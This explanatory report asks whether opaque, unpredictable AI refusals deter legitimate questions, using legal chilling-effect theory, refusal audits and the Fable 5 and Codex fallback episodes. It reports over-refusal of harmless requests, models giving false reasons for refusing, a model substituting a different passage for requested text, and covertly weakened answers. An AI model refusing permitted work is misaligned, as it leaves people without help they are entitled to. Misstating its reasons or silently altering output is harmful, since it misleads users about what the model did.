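# Chilling effects of opaque AI moderation on what users ask

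## What is a chilling effect, and how could it apply to questions put to an AI?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something legitimate because they fear a bad consequence or cannot predict whether one will follow. Lawyers first used the term for speech that people withhold under threatening or unclear laws, and researchers have since applied it to surveillance and social media. It may also apply to AI chatbots. Suppose a hospital nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol would endanger a patient of a given weight, and it declines in a single line without giving a reason. The next day she asks about opioids and gets the same line. A week later she wants to know how long naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose, keeps working. The chatbot would have answered, but she does not ask because she has concluded that it will not discuss overdoses.

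The nurse is hypothetical. A real one would be hard to find because the service's records would show two refusals and no further questions, just as they would for someone who had nothing else to ask.

### From free-speech law to private questions

In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney traces the term to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund. A year later, in *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an oath that Oklahoma required of its employees, including college teachers. They had to swear that they had not belonged in the past five years to any organization on a federal list of subversive groups. The Court rejected the oath because it treated members who did not know a group's purpose the same as those who did. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that such a demand had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the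 spirit" which teachers ought to cultivate. He also had in mind prospective teachers, who would grow timid about what they joined.

Most chilling-effect cases concern people who want to say something, but a chatbot user mostly wants to find something out, so the closer precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that the Treasury judged to be "communist political propaganda" and to notify the addressee by card. Addressees who wanted the item had to return the card within 20 days. Otherwise the Post Office destroyed it and assumed they wanted nothing similar in future.

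No law forbade anyone to read the material, and the government argued that returning a card was a mere inconvenience. The Court thought the requirement "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", especially on people such as schoolteachers without tenure, who might be afraid to request literature that officials had condemned. Justice William Brennan, concurring, wrote that the Constitution denies government the power of "inhibition as well as prohibition". He added that failing to return one card cut the addressee off from a whole class of publications, including some they might have wanted. The nurse similarly cuts herself off from a whole subject when she generalizes from two refusals.

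Penney summarizes the conventional legal understanding that grew out of such cases as the view that fear of legal punishment or a privacy harm leads people to censor themselves, even though what they would have said or done is lawful. Penney thinks this view is too narrow and puts more weight on conformity to social norms. Self-censorship, in this account, means holding back or altering what one would otherwise say or ask. People censor themselves for many reasons, including tact, but it is a chilling effect only when they withhold something legitimate because of a bad consequence they expect or cannot predict.

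Deterrence is a chilling effect only when the activity it discourages is legitimate. If someone planning to poison a relative asks a chatbot for an undetectable dose, is refused and gives up, the refusal has worked as intended. Frederick Schauer, whose 1978 article remains the leading legal account, called this "benign deterrence" and reserved "invidious chilling" for the loss of protected activity. The same refusal policy can produce both, so evidence that people have stopped asking about a subject does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

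Ordinary disappointment is harder to separate from chilling, because users narrow their requests in both cases. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study that paired chat transcripts with users' own accounts of how things turned out, includes a frustrated participant who "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That person doubted the chatbot's ability, whereas the nurse doubted whether the service would permit her question. A more capable model would win back the disappointed user, but the nurse needs to learn that her question is allowed. Real cases will often mix the two, since a bare "I can't help with that" can mean that the chatbot is unable to answer or that it isn't allowed to.

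How far the legal idea applies to AI is debatable. The First Amendment restrains the government, and most AI services belong to private companies, but this affects what a court could do about a chilling effect more than whether one exists. Penney's later *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a 2025 book, uses the term for threats from companies and online harassers as well as from the state. It is also not obvious that a private question counts as expression. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that even a casual question to a chatbot reflects an expressive choice, but FIRE is a free-speech advocacy group and was opposing lawsuits over chatbots' psychological effects, not refusals.

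The size of the threat is a more serious difference. The Oklahoma teachers risked losing their jobs, while a chatbot user who is refused usually loses a few seconds and perhaps feels accused of something. But most single questions matter little to the person asking, so even a small deterrent might be enough to stop them. The court cases can't show whether it is, because they concern much heavier penalties.

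### Refusals, over-refusals and opaque moderation

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. An answer that explains what paracetamol does to the liver but leaves out the dangerous dose is a partial refusal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines refusals more narrowly, as cases where a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind a chatbot) declines a request for safety or ethical reasons. It also describes a wide range of styles. Some refusals are brief and give no reason, some give an explanation or suggest an alternative, and some criticize the user for asking.

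A request is legitimate if the service's published rules allow it, and refusing a legitimate request is an over-refusal, or false positive. Engineers usually define over-refusal by harm rather than by published rules. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models that take spoken input, defines it as declining to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. For example, a model may refuse to explain "how to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program, because of the word "kill". *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses another model to judge responses and instructs it to look for refusals of queries that sound harmful but are benign.

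These definitions work well for questions about Python processes and less well for questions about overdoses. The same question about lethal doses is benign from a nurse but may not be from a person in despair. Published rules give a firmer standard for judging refusals, but they have two drawbacks. If a company's rules are vague, nobody outside it can say for certain whether a particular refusal was a mistake. And if the rules forbid a harmless request, refusing it doesn't count as a mistake, however much the refusal may matter to the person who wanted an answer.

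Over-refusal need not chill anyone. A programmer who knows that a chatbot balks at "kill" will write "stop" and carry on. The trouble starts when users cannot work out where the boundary lies, which is what the term opaque moderation describes: moderation whose rules, triggers or very occurrence users cannot see or predict. (Moderation here means any check that a service places on what people ask or what its system answers.)

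That definition covers two separate defects, opacity (users cannot see the rule) and unpredictability (similar requests get different results). *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes complaints about both from people who use Sora, OpenAI's video generator. "Videos disappear with no explanation" is about opacity, while "AI allowed this yesterday but not today" is about unpredictability.

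Moderation can be opaque without being inconsistent, or inconsistent without being opaque. A filter that always blocks the same secret list of words is opaque but consistent, and a patient user can reconstruct the list by trial and error. A company may also publish a clear rule but enforce it with a system whose results vary. Language models are prone to this because they normally choose each word partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched logs of real conversations for near-identical opening messages that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The largest sets of logs yielded hundreds of such pairs, some of them exact duplicates. Users can learn much less by trial and error here, since a single refusal or answer does not show how the model will respond next time.

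*Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that under free-speech law a court may strike down a statute as overbroad if it reaches substantially more speech than the Constitution allows, and as vague if people cannot tell what it prohibits. These defects resemble over-refusal and opacity in AI moderation, respectively. Judges apply both doctrines partly because they worry that people will stay silent rather than test a law's limits in court. Testing a chatbot's limits carries far less risk, at least where the service does not count failed attempts against the user's account.

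### What people may do after a refusal

Five responses are open to the nurse after her first refusal, and only one of them is a clear case of chilling.

| Response | What the nurse does | Chilling effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Sends the same question a second time | No |
| Reword | Adds that she is a nurse, or asks about "medication safety" in general | Borderline |
| Take the request elsewhere | Asks a pharmacist, a search engine or another chatbot | Borderline |
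| Drop the subject | Stops asking about overdoses | Yes, if she does so because she expects refusals of legitimate questions |
| Leave the service | Closes her account | Borderline |

When a user gives up on a question that the chatbot has just refused, the refusal itself blocked the question, which in Brennan's terms is prohibition. Chilling, or inhibition, begins with the next legitimate question that she thinks of but does not send.

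Rewording is a borderline case because it covers quite different acts. If the nurse adds her profession and gets the dose, she has lost a minute, but if she retreats to a general question about medication safety, she has censored herself, and the answer may be useless to her patient. Some users who reword are not deterred. The Sora study describes people who treat the restrictions as puzzles to solve. A count of reworded prompts would not distinguish between these cases.

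Displacement occurs when a person takes a request elsewhere instead of putting it to the AI service. Whether this counts as chilling depends on whose loss is at issue. If a nurse takes a legitimate question elsewhere because she expects the service to moderate it, the company loses that request. The nurse may lose nothing, and she may be better off if she asks a pharmacist. She is worse off if she turns to a less reliable chatbot or an anonymous forum.

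Leaving the service is the most drastic response and the hardest to interpret. When users leave because it keeps refusing their legitimate questions, the chilling effect is at its broadest, since they also stop making requests that no filter would have blocked. Leaving because of poor answers or a competitor's lower price isn't a chilling effect, but a closed account doesn't show which reason the user had.

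### Two questions

The subject comes down to two questions. Do refusals teach people to avoid legitimate requests? And how could anyone tell?

American courts have faced a version of the second for decades without settling it. According to *Chill*, the Supreme Court has never set out a test for when a claim of chilled speech is sufficient. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it turned away people who said Army surveillance had inhibited them, ruling that a "subjective 'chill'" was not a specific enough harm. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had demanded no proof of any actual burden. Penney cites a review by Leslie Kendrick that called the empirical basis for chilling-effect claims weak and "flimsy". Later research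 on surveillance has improved on that, but the history is a reason not to presume a chill merely because the conditions for one seem present.

Researchers have rarely tested the first question directly among AI users. They have mostly measured opinions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had people rate different styles of response and found that flat refusals drew the most negative reactions, while answers that complied in part drew the least negative ones. These ratings don't show whether people who dislike a refusal later avoid the subject.

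Kireyev's study is the closest to a direct test because it looks at what people did. Models sometimes refuse one message and answer a nearly identical one by chance. Kireyev uses this variation as a natural experiment, comparing how often refused and answered users sent another message in the same conversation. Thirteen samples, each covering one model's conversations from one source, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of a further message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no statistically distinguishable effect. In one of those six the estimate was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

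So refusals do drive some people out of a conversation, at least on the models in those logs, which are older than the ones most people use now. But the measure was not designed to detect chilling, and it doesn't separate the five responses. It counts users as having stayed if they repeat or reword the refused question, but also if they switch to a safer subject and never return to the first one, which is the response closest to the nurse's. Users who stop may have gone to ask a colleague, or may come back the next day with the same question.

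## How do AI services block requests, and how much of this can users see?

When the nurse's chatbot declined her question about paracetamol, she could not tell which part of the service had blocked it. The language model may have been trained to decline such questions, or a separate filter may have caught hers before it reached the model. She would have seen much the same message either way. Services can also divert a request or weaken the answer without showing a refusal, and the user might not know they have done so.

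### The path of a single request

Her question may first go through a classifier, a separate automated system that screens requests or answers for forbidden content. If the question gets through, the model itself may decline to answer, because developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful. If the model does answer, a classifier may check the answer too. A service that flags her question can either refuse it or use a fallback, passing the question to a less capable model.

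| Layer | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines all or part of the request | A reply in prose, with or without a reason |
| Classifier | The service blocks the request or removes the answer | An error, a generic notice or a blurred image |
| Fallback | A less capable model answers | An answer, on some services with a notice |
| Silent weakening | The main model gives a deliberately poorer answer | What looks like a normal answer |
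| Warning | The service tells the user that it suspects a violation | A message about rules or risk |
| Account restriction | Later requests get extra checks, a weaker model or no answer at all | Delays, notices or a closed account |

Not every service uses all of these, and the nurse would learn different things from each. With a labeled fallback, she knows that a filter acted and still gets an answer. She would notice a silently weakened answer only if she already knew the subject. Account restrictions also affect her later questions, including ones unrelated to overdoses.

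### What companies publish about their rules

A user who wanted to know the limits in advance would start with the company's policies. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed the policies of 14 generative AI tools from US-headquartered companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected most of the policies in September 2024 and those of Meta AI and xAI that December. Three researchers coded the text for what each tool prohibited, how it detected violations and what the consequences were.

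Moderation rules for the 14 AI tools studied were scattered over 44 web pages, including terms of service and help articles. Only CivitAI, an image-generation site, had a dedicated content policy that listed everything it forbade. The rules for all 14 tools described prohibited uses in broad language, and companies disclosed little about enforcement. Seven mentioned automated filters and five mentioned human reviewers, but the documentation for the image generator Firefly, for instance, referred only to "available technologies, vendors, or processes". Claude's help pages acknowledged that its safety features "may make mistakes through false positives or false negatives".

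Ten of the tools had policies that described blocking or removing content, and three had policies that described warning users. Five tied account restrictions specifically to the content people tried to generate. Only five clearly outlined an appeal outside the courts, and most of these appeals applied to restricted accounts, not to blocked requests or removed answers. Three tools invited feedback from users who questioned a decision about content. DreamStudio, another image generator, suggested that anyone unhappy with a blurred picture try a different prompt.

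These policies are two years old, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some pages. They analyzed what companies wrote, not what the tools did, although the second half of the paper covers what users reported on Reddit. The lack of appeals matters to the nurse, who gave up on the subject after two refusals and never lost her account. If nobody reviews individual refusals, she has no official way to learn that one was a mistake.

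### Changes without notice

Enforcement can also change while the written policy stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system for detecting such changes. The researchers started with 421 topics, most from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, and matched these to 3,121 Wikipedia articles. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, the system prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chat model to repeat each article word for word. The researchers added GPT-5 after its release that August. They also ran the articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that developers can use separately.

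Wikipedia suited the purpose because its tone is neutral, which leaves little except the subject of an article that is likely to trigger a block. The researchers also used a fixed version of each article, so later edits could not explain a change in the results.

Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. GPT-5 had previously repeated every article on abortion, but in the first week of September it refused "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", mentioning dosages and procedural details in its replies. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30%.

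OpenAI had not announced any change to its abortion policy. The researchers note that Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication at the time, but could not establish a connection, or even confirm that anyone at OpenAI had decided on a change. The percentages are also each based on only about ten articles, so some of the change in them could be due to chance.

To check, the researchers repeated several of the requests 100 times each. "History of abortion" was refused every time, and an unrelated article on skilled workers was never refused. "Anti-abortion movements" was refused 75 times, though it had never been refused in the regular runs. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. Someone who requested "Anti-abortion movements" once and received the article would not have known that most attempts failed.

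The models' explanations for refusing were not much help either. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, citing its "extraordinary length and complexity", yet it repeated longer articles on more than 380 occasions. GPT-5 refused some articles, saying they contained recent claims it could not verify, but repeated many others about equally recent events. A user who believed these reasons would misunderstand the rules.

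Some responses did not look like refusals. When the researchers asked DeepSeek's model to repeat text about Taiwan, it produced a different passage describing the island as an "inalienable part of China". In other cases, a model agreed to repeat an article but stopped partway. The researchers left these responses out of their refusal rates, so the rates understate how often the models failed to do as asked.

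### Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Outside auditors can only guess at a company's intentions, but with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explained its reasons and then publicly changed course. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, Anthropic considered the model's hacking and biology skills dangerous enough to need new classifiers. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user.

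Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. The rate varied widely between users, because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back at launch. Many programmers would never have seen a fallback, while a biology student might have seen one in almost every session. The nurse's question about naloxone would probably have fallen back too, though Opus 4.8 may well have answered it.

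What people saw also depended on how they reached the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the web, desktop and mobile apps switched models automatically and named the one that answered. When developers connected their own software to Fable 5, a blocked request failed and returned a category for the reason, unless they had arranged for another model to take over. Someone using a product built on Fable 5 would see only as much of this as the developer chose to show.

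Anthropic disclosed another safeguard only in the 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it applied to work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Goldman cites Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. The revised system card describes the safeguard but gives no figure.

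AI researchers and developers objected within hours. Some opposed any restriction on their work, but much of the anger was about the concealment. Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff", and by June 11 it had revised the system card to describe a visible fallback to Opus instead.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its original reasoning. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can be "targeted more narrowly", which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

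This argument has some merit. A notice that helps the nurse understand what happened also gives feedback to someone trying to get around the filter, and a company that expects probing may widen the filter to compensate. Anthropic warned that the correction might cause more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A service can therefore become more transparent while diverting more harmless requests.

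Even if the invisible safeguard had a low false-positive rate, people who knew about it could no longer be sure whether a poor answer about AI research was an ordinary failure or a deliberate one. Behnam Neyshabur, who had previously co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, imagined asking for help with AI for Alzheimer's research and being told "I'm becoming a bit dumb." Anthropic said its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but users could not check this from the answers they received.

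Soon after the reversal, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of export controls that the US government had imposed over a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier also blocks.

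On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's own testing. Anthropic said it had knowingly launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a safety margin, the original classifier was also meant to catch requests that were very likely benign. To shrink that margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, sought comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data.

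Anthropic expected the change to greatly reduce fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5. The nurse was better off, but her question about a dangerous dose of paracetamol involves both a clinical task and toxicology, so she still could not be sure which model would answer it.

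The 85% is a relative figure, so it does not show how many harmless requests the classifier still diverts. Anyone who had concluded in June that Fable 5 was no use for biology would not have known that this had changed unless they tried again or read the announcement.

Cybersecurity users waited longer, but in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some of them could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users had been looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is weak evidence, because companies that route requests among models benefit when customers spread their work around, but it suggests that a labeled fallback can still drive people elsewhere.

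### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, also moved from hidden rerouting toward visible notices. In February 2026, a subscriber wrote in the Hacker News forum post *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. One log can't show why the switch happened, but a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the company as saying it was rerouting some people because of cybersecurity checks and planned to add notifications.

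The notices had arrived by late April, when *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described how the system worked. If a classifier detected signs of suspicious cyber activity, the system rerouted the request to GPT-5.2 and the tool displayed a message. After repeated flags, the system could reroute all of a user's requests until the restriction lapsed or the user resolved the flags through the Trusted Access program. In its description of that program, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated its policies and classifiers.

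By June 2026, OpenAI had a help page explaining the messages that users of its GPT-5.6 models might see, which gave them much more information than the February subscriber had. One message announces "additional safety checks" and offers a faster but less capable model. If the request fails the checks, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says that such a notice alone does not mean the user has broken a rule, and it promises that this control will not switch models without telling the user.

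The same page says that after a high volume of requests that the automated systems consider risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to every request from the account. OpenAI planned to extend this across products, so that activity in Codex or ChatGPT could affect the other. A security researcher's work on Monday could then slow down a question about a recipe on Tuesday, and the message would not identify the earlier requests responsible. Harmless attempts to find out where the limits lie can therefore lead to checks on unrelated requests. Users can report a mistaken block, but a thumbs-down on a response does not immediately lift the account-level checks. For outside developers, OpenAI's technical documentation says the company may temporarily revoke access to a model after suspicious cybersecurity activity and return the error code "cyber_policy".

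ChatGPT's switching between models in emotional conversations was harder for users to see, at least when OpenAI introduced it in 2025. OpenAI (2025) described a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing acute distress, to models it considers better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to individual messages, and The Decoder reported that it became obvious only if users asked the model about it. The switch was meant to give someone in distress a better answer, so it isn't strictly a fallback to a weaker model. But users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it, and someone writing about a bereavement might notice only a change in tone.

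### How often do services refuse harmless requests?

Published figures from 2025 and 2026 are mostly low, but they measure different things. The Wikipedia audit comes closest to measuring over-refusal, because asking a model to repeat an encyclopedia article is about as harmless as a request on a sensitive subject can be. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the articles and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%.

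Length was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models' rates would be a little over 1%, although the Uyghur article gives reason to doubt that length was always the real cause. Over the whole audit period, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the articles (5.5%), and GPT-5 did the same with 62 (2%). Few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, so the refusal rates for ordinary questions could be higher or lower.

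Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions isn't an over-refusal rate for Fable 5, because it includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, and a fallback still produces an answer. It also counts sessions, each of which may contain many requests. In tests of the model's own refusals, Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" on benign prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and political bias. Both findings can be true, because classifiers can divert requests on whole subjects even if the model itself seldom refuses.

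OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. In a cybersecurity evaluation described by Fortune (2026), Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests that OpenAI wanted it to refuse, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But Fortune adds that Astra may also refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests. Most users may therefore meet fewer refusals with a new model while security researchers meet more.

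These numbers don't measure how often a service refuses legitimate requests in everyday use. To calculate that, someone would have to check a sample of real refusals against the published rules, and only the companies hold the full records. Even then, an average would be a poor guide to any one person's experience. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate in English was 2.5%, but it was 31% on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, so a student of Chinese politics could be refused far more often than most users.

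## Why might unpredictable refusals stop people from making legitimate requests?

Most published figures suggest that AI services refuse only a few percent of harmless requests. The loss would be small if each refusal only denied the user one answer, but larger if refusals also discouraged people from asking later questions. Legal scholars have two main explanations of how that could happen. People may weigh the risk of speaking and decide against it, or they may be unsure and fall back on what they think is socially acceptable. Both theories come from work on law and surveillance, so applying them to chatbots is an inference.

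### Schauer: fear of a mistake

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, treated chilling effects as a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under risk. Suppose a woman wants to say something lawful. If the law is vague, she may not be sure it permits her words. Even if she is sure, a court might rule wrongly, and defending herself would cost money whatever the verdict. Schauer wrote that a rational person has to consider being punished for lawful conduct "because of the fallibility inherent in the legal process" (quoted in Penney). If that risk outweighs what she would gain by speaking, she keeps quiet.

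The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case from Alabama. Under the state's rule, critics of an official had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or risk almost unlimited damages. Justice Brennan wrote that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", holding back even true statements because they might be unable to prove them in court or afford to try.

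The nurse has both of Schauer's problems. She does not know whether the service permits questions about overdoses, and even if she read the policy and found that it does, a classifier might still flag her question by mistake. But Schauer's theory also requires a penalty. He had in mind fines, imprisonment, civil liability and the loss of government benefits, and a chatbot's refusal brings none of these.

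### Penney: looking for the norm

Penney doubts that people make this calculation. They seldom know the law well enough, and many psychology experiments show that they often don't weigh drawbacks against benefits. One review of research on criminal deterrence called the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". Fear of punishment also can't easily explain why people read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism after the 2013 revelations of U.S. surveillance, since reading them was legal.

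Like Schauer, Penney thinks that chilling effects start with uncertainty, but the two differ on how people resolve it. Penney's evidence includes an experiment from the 1930s in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move in the dark, so nobody could be sure of the answer. People's estimates varied widely when they were alone. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their estimates converged, and they kept to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them individually.

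People mostly use chatbots alone, and that last result suggests that they could follow a norm with nobody watching. However, Sherif's participants had first heard what other people thought, whereas the nurse may not know what anyone else asks a chatbot and may have only the refusal to go on. Penney notes that norms have more influence when a legitimate authority expresses them, and that people under stress sometimes act on a single piece of evidence. "I can't help with that" might therefore be enough to persuade her that the question was improper. This depends on whether users regard a chatbot as any kind of authority on what is proper, which Sherif's experiment can't show.

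Penney also argues that chilling effects can make people behave more conventionally, not only silence them. The nurse who settles for a general question about medication safety is an example, because she still asks but changes her question to one she thinks is more acceptable.

Margot Kaminski and Shane Witnov had already used social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* (2015) to examine how surveillance affects speech and private inquiry. In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a response to Penney, Levy finds the conformity argument persuasive and values it partly for the new empirical questions it raises. One such question is whether the argument holds for people using a chatbot.

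### Where the two theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly over vague rules. Schauer would expect a vaguer rule to make people more cautious. Penney expects a general statute to have little effect, because most people do not know what it says. Penney also cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, who found that vague laws let people interpret their obligations in their own favor. If Penney is right, a vague usage policy would chill few users, because many would never read it and some of those who did would decide that it allowed what they wanted.

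Unpredictability could also make people careless. The legal scholar Dru Stevenson, whom Penney quotes, argued that people who regard legal sanctions as unknowable become either too cautious or too careless. A user who thinks refusals are random might stop worrying about them.

Penney expects much stronger effects from anything directed at the individual. In a 2017 study, Penney compared people's responses to several scenarios, including a vague new law about online speech, government surveillance of their internet use, and a personal legal threat. The law had the least effect and the personal threat the most. Penney later drew a quadratic "chilling effects curve" through these three results and suggested using it to predict the strength of chilling effects elsewhere. The ordering is plausible, but a quadratic curve can fit any three levels, so its shape adds little. The study also recorded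 responses to scenarios, which may differ from what people do.

A warning addressed to one user should therefore have a stronger chilling effect than a page of rules. Finding such an effect would not show that Penney is right and Schauer wrong, because a personal warning also makes punishment seem more likely. Penney accepts that deterrence can work when enforcement is targeted, swift and certain.

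Reassurance would be a better test of the theories. Suppose the service convinced the nurse that refusals never affect her account. She should start asking again if she had stopped for fear of a penalty, but the promise would make less difference if she had stopped because the question seemed improper. In that case, hearing that other nurses often ask about overdoses might help her more, although she would also learn from this that the service sometimes answers.

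### Kendrick's criticism

Kendrick, in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, identifies a weakness in the legal argument that applies to both theories. Claiming that a law chills speech means predicting what people would have said without it, which nobody can observe. Schauer had conceded something similar, calling the theory's assumptions about behavior "most likely unprovable" (quoted in Penney, 2016, *Chilling Effects*). The privacy scholar Daniel Solove described the resulting dilemma for courts. If they accept people's word that they were chilled, anyone can make the claim, but if they demand proof, people will often have none.

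Kendrick finds the same problem with remedies. Since *Sullivan*, American libel law has protected some false statements so that people aren't afraid to make true ones. Deciding how many falsehoods to protect requires predicting how much more true speech each extra allowance would produce. An AI company that loosened a classifier to avoid discouraging legitimate questions would face a similar decision. It would have to let through some requests it would rather block, without knowing how many discouraged users would return.

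Kendrick accepts the intuition that people speak less when they are more likely to be penalized, and thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the concern merely because nobody can measure it. She objects that judges build precise rules on guesses and so invoke chilling effects inconsistently.

The criticism applies with some force to AI, where the penalties are smaller and intuition is a worse guide. But the missing comparison is easier to make for AI than for a statute that applies to everyone at once. Kireyev's natural experiment provided one, but only for whether people continued the same conversation.

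### A simple model of the decision to ask

Schauer's reasoning is easy to turn into arithmetic. Let *b* be the benefit of an answer, compared with the user's next-best source. Let *c* be the cost of a refusal, such as embarrassment or trouble with the account, and let *k* be the effort of asking, which the user spends either way. If the user expects a refusal with probability *p*, the expected gain from asking is

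(1 − *p*)*b* − *pc* − *k*.

This is positive only when *p* is below (*b* − *k*)/(*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, a user who finds a refusal half as bad as an answer is good has a *c* of 0.5 and a limit of 0.6. This user will ask as long as a refusal seems less than 60% likely. A user who fears a warning or a ban might have a *c* of 2, which lowers the limit to 0.3. These values are illustrative and do not come from data on AI users.

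Users must also learn how likely a refusal is. Suppose both users' initial beliefs follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. They begin as though they had already seen one refusal and four answers, so they expect a refusal 20% of the time. Each new refusal or answer adds one to the matching count.

| Refusals in a row | Expected chance of refusal | Untroubled user (limit 0.6) | Fearful user (limit 0.3) |
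|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | Asks | Asks |
| 1 | 0.33 | Asks | Stops |
| 2 | 0.43 | Asks | Has stopped |
| 3 | 0.50 | Asks | Has stopped |
| 4 | 0.56 | Asks | Has stopped |
| 5 | 0.60 | Stops | Has stopped |

Suppose the service actually refuses 10% of these requests, at random. A tenth of the fearful users will be refused on their first request and stop there. Others will stop later, for example after two refusals in their first five requests, which brings the total to about 16%. All of them are wrong to stop, because at a 10% refusal rate asking is worth 0.6 on average even to a fearful user. Only about one in 100,000 untroubled users will stop, because that takes something like five refusals in a row at the start.

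The order of answers and refusals also matters. A fearful user who gets an answer and then a refusal puts the chance of another refusal at 29% and keeps asking. If the refusal comes first, she stops asking and never gets the answer that would have changed her mind.

The nurse gave up after two refusals. If she treats all her overdose questions as one subject, the model matches her behavior when *c* is at least 1.1 but less than 1.7, which means a refusal would have to bother her somewhat more than an answer would help her.

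A single refusal changes expectations less when people have more experience. Someone who also expects refusals 20% of the time, but bases this on 20 past requests instead of 5, would raise that estimate to only 24% after one refusal. Even with the fearful user's limit of 30%, this person would not stop until the third refusal in a row. Under this model, newcomers and people trying a subject for the first time are therefore the easiest to discourage.

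Kendrick's criticism applies to the model too, because whoever picks *c* largely decides whether any chilling appears. The model also doesn't properly represent Penney's theory. Although *c* can include embarrassment, people who follow a norm without thinking are not weighing pros and cons.

### The hot stove effect

Users who stop making legitimate requests have no way to correct their mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March described the general problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. People who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly stop collecting information about whatever they avoid.

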